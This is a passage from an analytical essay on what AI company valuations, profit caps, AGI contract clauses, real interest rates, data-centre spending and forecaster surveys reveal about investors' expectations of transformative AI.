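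A contract can limit investors' profits. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit. If an investor sees a 1% chance that a company grows a thousandfold, that chance is worth ten times the investment without a cap, but only the investment itself with OpenAI's cap. The same belief therefore supports a price only a tenth as high.

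OpenAI's documents also used to warn investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. If investors had taken this seriously, they would have valued OpenAI mainly for what it might earn before AGI.

OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, and investors now hold ordinary or preferred shares in a public benefit corporation. Its prices from before and after that date are therefore for different rights to its profits. If investors in 2024 expected to keep a smaller share of the profits from a very large success than those in 2026, some of the increase in price could have come from the change in structure rather than a change in opinion about AI.

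Some limits remain. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation still controls the company, and it will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That right dilutes other shareholders only if OpenAI does extremely well. Caps also remain in a new subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which helps businesses adopt AI. Its outside investors get a minimum return of 17.5% and capped profits, according to an Axios report that Peterson cites. We can learn very little from the price of such an investment about how large a success the investors can imagine.

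Anthropic's shareholders have no cap on their returns, but their power is limited. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance their financial interests against those of everyone its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust generally elects the majority of its directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If Anthropic became powerful enough to choose between enormous profits and providing its technology cheaply, public shareholders could not insist that it pursue the profits.

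Competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Peterson cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel, where customers used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) from OpenAI's models in July 2026 as in June. At OpenAI's published prices, the value of that use grew by only about 15%, so the average price per token must have fallen by roughly 40%, probably in part because customers switched to cheaper models. These figures cover one platform over a short period, but they show that the use of AI can grow much faster than the revenue from it.

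A government might also tax the profits of a company with transformative AI, regulate its prices or take it over. Shareholders could also receive nothing because AI had caused a catastrophe or the existing system of property had broken down. An investor who expects such a disaster has no reason to pay more for the shares, however likely they think it is.

Together these effects can be very large. Suppose success creates $10 trillion of value, but competition leaves the company only 30% of it. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the state takes the profits and, if it doesn't, an even chance that shares no longer pay anything. Success is then worth $750 billion to shareholders on average, which raises SSI's implied chance of success from 2% to 26%. Estimates based on the same $32 billion price now range from 0.32% to 26%, with no change in the facts about SSI.

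Some investors may instead pay more for AI shares as insurance. Someone who expects AI to destroy their job or damage their other investments might accept a lower expected return in exchange for being richer if that happens. The price would then imply too high a chance of transformative AI. This motive makes more sense for ordinary savers than for the professional funds that lead private rounds.

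Investors who used something like Peterson's assumptions were counting on Anthropic to generate most of its cash after 2036, so they can't also have been confident that AGI would arrive by 2030 and make shares worthless. They might have expected slower progress, or rapid progress in a world where companies still pay dividends, and those are very different forecasts.

### More direct evidence of beliefs

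Contracts that mention AGI are also hard to interpret, even though they seem to put a price on the technology itself. Press reports linked the milestone for Amazon's last $35 billion investment in OpenAI to AGI, but a stock market listing would have triggered the same payment. Even if the AGI condition were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of when Amazon expected AGI.

AGI can also be defined financially. In December 2024, The Information reported that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a very popular chatbot, or miss it with a far more capable system that rivals had copied. Betting that OpenAI will meet this definition is therefore more a bet on its business than on its technology.

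An AGI clause is most informative when one side pays to change it. If a clause would save OpenAI $50 billion when AGI arrives, and OpenAI gives it up for $5 billion, then OpenAI presumably puts the chance of using the clause at 10% or less (ignoring discounting). The April 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft came close to this case. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI was to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The amendment instead set an end date of 2030 and capped the total.

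If OpenAI had been sure that the panel would confirm AGI in 2028, accepting the later date would have been expensive. But OpenAI also gained a cap on its payments and the freedom to supply its models through Amazon, and no one outside the companies can tell how much each concession was worth.

Investors' stated reasons are easier to find. Peterson looked at what several of Anthropic's backers had published and found that they stressed adoption by large businesses and AI agents that handle complicated work. One investor at Sequoia had written an essay in 2023 about intelligence that compounds as AI improves AI, but it didn't explain a price.

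Such statements are partly advertising. But an investor trying to make its portfolio sound exciting could easily have talked about superintelligence, so the emphasis on business customers is mildly informative. Reuters reported that investors preparing for Anthropic's listing were applying multiples to its revenue forecast for 2028. A valuation of $2 trillion is about ten times that forecast. Investors using this method need an opinion on Anthropic's sales in two years and on how the market will value them then, but they don't need one on AGI.

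Anthropic's prospectus is more direct evidence of what the company expects from AI. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Misleading statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so what Anthropic writes there deserves more weight than an interview or a blog post.

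The document is still evidence about Anthropic's managers rather than its investors. The buyers of its shares read the document but may have bought them for the revenue growth. Those who invested in May did so five months before the full text became public, although they may have heard the same plan in private. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology and tries to sound like a normal company, so the document isn't a neutral record of its managers' views either.

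Changes in price between rounds that are close together can reveal more than any single price, because many of the unknown assumptions cancel out. The same investors probably didn't change their discount rate or their view of government intervention within a few months. SSI is the best example because it had no revenue to explain a change. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* gives its valuation in September 2024 as $5 billion, and by April 2025 the valuation had reached $32 billion. The assumptions that imply a 2% chance at the April price imply only a 0.3% chance at the September price.

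SSI's valuation rose sixfold over almost the same period that OpenAI's headline valuation rose from $157 billion to $300 billion. Greater optimism about AI should have benefited both companies, so most of SSI's much larger increase was probably specific to SSI. Investors may have learned something encouraging about its research, or more of them may have been competing for a small number of shares. The increase is evidence about who might build superintelligence, but only weak evidence about when.

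Anthropic's listing lets forecasters compare valuations over shorter periods. Mowshowitz notes that when its third-quarter revenue came out in October, prediction-market estimates of its value fell by about 4%. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, but traders had hoped for more. Now that its shares trade every day, a forecaster can make the same comparison for news about capability, such as the release of a much better model. If Anthropic's shares rise that day while its rivals' shares fall, investors have changed their minds about which company will win. If they all rise together, the news is more likely to have changed what investors expect of AI.

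## Comparing the answer with interest rates, spending and surveys

The price of an AI company, private or public, can change for reasons that have little to do with AI. A forecaster who uses such a price to infer what investors believe about AI should check the inference against evidence with different flaws. Interest rates don't depend on which AI laboratory wins. Companies that build data centres lose money if they misjudge demand, and survey respondents can say when they expect a particular advance in AI.

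### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that forecasters should watch long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. They consider AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates.

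Suppose someone consumes $100 of goods this year and expects to consume $130 next year. If doubling their consumption would halve the value of an extra dollar to them, a dollar next year is worth only 77 cents to them today. They will lend a dollar only if they get at least $1.30 back, which is 30% interest. If they expected their consumption to grow by only 2%, they would accept 2% interest. A risk of extinction also raises the interest rate lenders require. A lender who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect needs $1.11 back for each dollar lent.

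Economists summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. In the example γ is 1, so each extra point of growth adds roughly a point to real rates. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, attributes this rule of thumb to Halperin.

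The effect is much smaller if investors see fast growth as unlikely. Suppose the economy will grow 2% a year for ten years, except that AI may raise growth to 30% a year for the last five. The same reasoning, without impatience or extinction, gives these rates on a ten-year loan:

| Chance of fast growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 15.2% |

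A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates. An extra dollar would matter less to people in a much richer future, so lenders give that future little weight. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth, but only weak evidence that people don't see a small chance of it.

Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But the American data begin only in 1999, and applying the pattern to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond them.

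Some economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods rather than more of the old ones, people may want to save for them. Someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment in 2036 that adds 20 years of life has a reason to save now, however rich they expect to be.

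People may also save more because they fear losing their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. That would make Anthropic's May price of $965 billion harder to explain, since investors who want more than 20% a year need far more future profit than they would at Peterson's 15%.

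A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In that model, the wealth households own when AI arrives determines how much automated labour they control, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. So even the direction of the effect depends on who gains from AI and what they own beforehand.

### Where real rates stand

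Chow and colleagues first made their argument in an online essay in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. Real rates have since risen a great deal. They are usually measured by the yield on TIPS, American government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.653% at an auction in September 2026, the highest since 2008 (杨, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高*). By 3 December the yield was 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

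Halperin told Roytburg in September that real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021. He attributed some of the rise to spending on data centres but thought rates were still far below what explosive growth would require. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he describes rates as a gut check that can count against 30% growth in the next decade or two, but he thinks an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

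Analysts disagree about how much of the rise comes from AI. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to it, mostly through higher growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If AI also caused a fifth of the rise in real rates since 2021, it would account for 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, which by Halperin's rule corresponds to about the same amount of extra growth. This estimate is rough because ING was explaining a shorter period and yields that aren't adjusted for inflation.

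Borrowing could also raise rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise in real yields to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. A company may borrow to meet existing demand, so this part of the rise need not reflect a belief in much faster growth.

Two scares in the autumn of 2026 offered a partial test. On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell 0.09 percentage points even though new inflation figures were worse than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to worries about AI. This explanation fits the idea that AI had been holding yields up.

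In early November AI shares fell again, this time because investors expected tighter rules for data centres after the midterm elections. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points out that the interest rate investors expect for the ten years starting in 2036 did not fall, and concludes that government deficits, not AI, explain high long-term yields. But investors who thought the new rules would delay AI by a few years had little reason to change their view of the economy after 2036, so the unchanged rate doesn't show whether deficits or AI explain the high yields.

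### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked directly for the effect of AI news on American government bond yields. They took 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They measured how yields changed between 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release and 30 after it, and also tried a window of 15 trading days on each side.

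Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to the model.

To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they estimated that a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. They also found that yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, but not around the other 13.

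Good news about AI therefore seems to have lowered interest rates, although the simplest theory predicts a rise. According to Roytburg, Halperin interprets this to mean that releases have on average disappointed the market. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a standard model, each release would have cut either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so the yearly chance would have had to start at least that high. It is hard to believe that bond investors in 2022 saw a 3% chance every year of either outcome.

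Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that don't require disappointment:

- **Unequal gains:** AI may enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less, as in Maresca's 2026 model.
- **More saving:** Wealthy households save a larger part of any gain, and some of that money goes into bonds.
- **Safer government debt:** Faster growth raises tax revenue more than public spending. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in.

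There is some evidence against the third explanation. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of such declines.

A larger problem is that the result depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it away. The technology in open and closed models is similar, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or the pattern may have another cause.

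Together, the two studies give some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show whether a fall in yields means higher or lower hopes for it. Share prices don't clarify this, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the releases.

### Spending on data centres

A headline valuation is extrapolated from a small sale of shares, while capital spending is money that companies pay out. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* listed 2026 spending plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

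Their longer-term commitments are even larger. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* cites a Bloomberg count for these four companies and Oracle. The count includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Because of the building boom, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

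These companies expect demand for computing to grow. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will reach $1.6 trillion a year by 2031, about twice the 2026 level. But a company can have good reasons to invest heavily without expecting transformative AI.

One reason a company buys chips is that its current products sell. Suppose it spends $100 billion on chips that last five years and earn $30 billion a year after running costs. Its return is about 15% a year even if AI models never improve. That was a plausible bet in 2026, when compute was scarce. Such a purchase is evidence about demand up to 2031, whereas most of Anthropic's valuation depends on cash it would generate after 2036. A 30-year data center lease covers that later period, but the tenant might be able to use the building for other kinds of computing.

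Rivalry can also make companies build more than they would like. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would bring in only $60 billion of new profit, but a company that doesn't build one will lose $70 billion of existing profit to a rival that does. The company would lose $40 billion by building and $70 billion by not building, so it builds. Its rival reasons the same way, and together they spend $200 billion on two data centres that they expect to lose money on.

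Spending isn't fully independent of the other evidence either. According to Halperin, data centre construction runs at around 2% of American GDP and is part of the reason real rates have risen. A forecaster who treats high spending and high rates as two separate signs of optimism is partly double-counting.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can collect dates directly, so there is no need to infer them from prices. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

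The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would be without it. An expert who sees an 80% chance of the milestone happening this century, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does, sees only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050.

Other questions get very different answers. Andrews and Farboodi note that since late 2023 Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. The two groups may disagree, but the institute's test was also harder, since AI could match people on a set of exams long before it outperforms the best tenth of professionals in every office job. In the survey Halperin helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth.

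None of these people risked money on their answers, and few of them buy shares in AI laboratories. Investor surveys cover the right people but may not measure their expectations of AI. According to a headline linked from 杨's report, a disorderly rise in bond yields replaced an AI bubble as fund managers' biggest worry in a Bank of America survey in September 2026. An investor can fear a bubble in AI shares whether they expect human-level AI in 2030 or 2060.

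### How high valuations and modest rates can both be right

Different people set Anthropic's share price and bond yields, so the two can reflect different expectations about growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while real rates and the surveys suggest about half a percentage point of extra growth. The investors who paid full price for Anthropic's shares in May invested $59.5 billion and were probably more optimistic than most. Kung and colleagues give the market value of American government debt as $32.1 trillion, about 540 times as much. Anthropic's investors could all expect explosive growth without visibly affecting bond yields.

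The valuation may not require explosive economic growth. In Peterson's main case, Anthropic has to reach $1,469 billion in revenue in ten years. The American economy produced about $30 trillion in 2025, and at 2% growth it would produce about $36.6 trillion ten years later. If all of Anthropic's revenue were extra American output, growth would rise to 2.4% a year. Adding the revenue OpenAI needs would raise it to about 2.75%.

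By Halperin's rule of thumb, those growth rates would add 0.4 to 0.75 percentage points to real interest rates, which is easy to reconcile with a yield of 2.95%. The true effect could be smaller, because both companies sell abroad and some of their revenue replaces spending on wages or other software. It could be larger, because customers usually gain more than they pay. If Anthropic's customers gained three times what they paid, growth would be about 3.2%.

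The share price, bond yields and surveys are all consistent with Anthropic becoming one of the world's largest companies in an economy that grows somewhat faster. They conflict only if a forecaster takes the $965 billion valuation as a sign that investors confidently expect economic growth of 10% or 30% within ten years. Most bond investors evidently don't expect that, unless Maresca's newer model is right about rates.

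### What a fall in valuations would mean

Suppose that next year investors raise their required return on AI companies from 15% to 17%, perhaps because government borrowing has pushed up interest rates. Anthropic's models keep improving as before, and nobody changes their forecast of its revenue or margins. Under Peterson's formula, the company's value would still fall by 24%, from $965 billion to about $737 billion. The fall would be due only to the higher required return, though the press might call it the end of the AI boom.

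Anthropic's share price could fall even as investors became more optimistic about AI. If they came to expect faster growth across the whole economy and real interest rates rose by two percentage points as a result, Anthropic would need about 31% more cash every year to keep its old value, and competition could stop it from earning that much. Chow and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer interest rates to share prices as a signal.

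Valuations can also be too high even when the technology succeeds. Wang and Chen point to the late 1990s, when investors dramatically overvalued many internet companies, although search and online shopping later became central to the economy. Anyone who took the crash in those shares as a sign that the internet would fail would have been wrong.

A fall in valuations would be evidence of slower progress if it came with other signs of disappointment. For example, investors might sell shares in laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies together after a new generation of models turned out hardly better than the last. Customers might stop paying extra for the newest models, and large technology companies might cancel chip orders. If real interest rates also fell, a higher discount rate could not explain the fall in valuations.

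A fall in valuations could later slow AI progress even if news about AI didn't cause it, because laboratories pay for part of their computing by selling shares. A laboratory worth $1 trillion after a funding round can raise $60 billion by selling 6% of its shares. At $500 billion, it has to sell 12% to raise the same amount, and its owners may decide to build less. A lower valuation matters more for OpenAI, which has a large projected deficit, than for Google, which doesn't rely on funding rounds.
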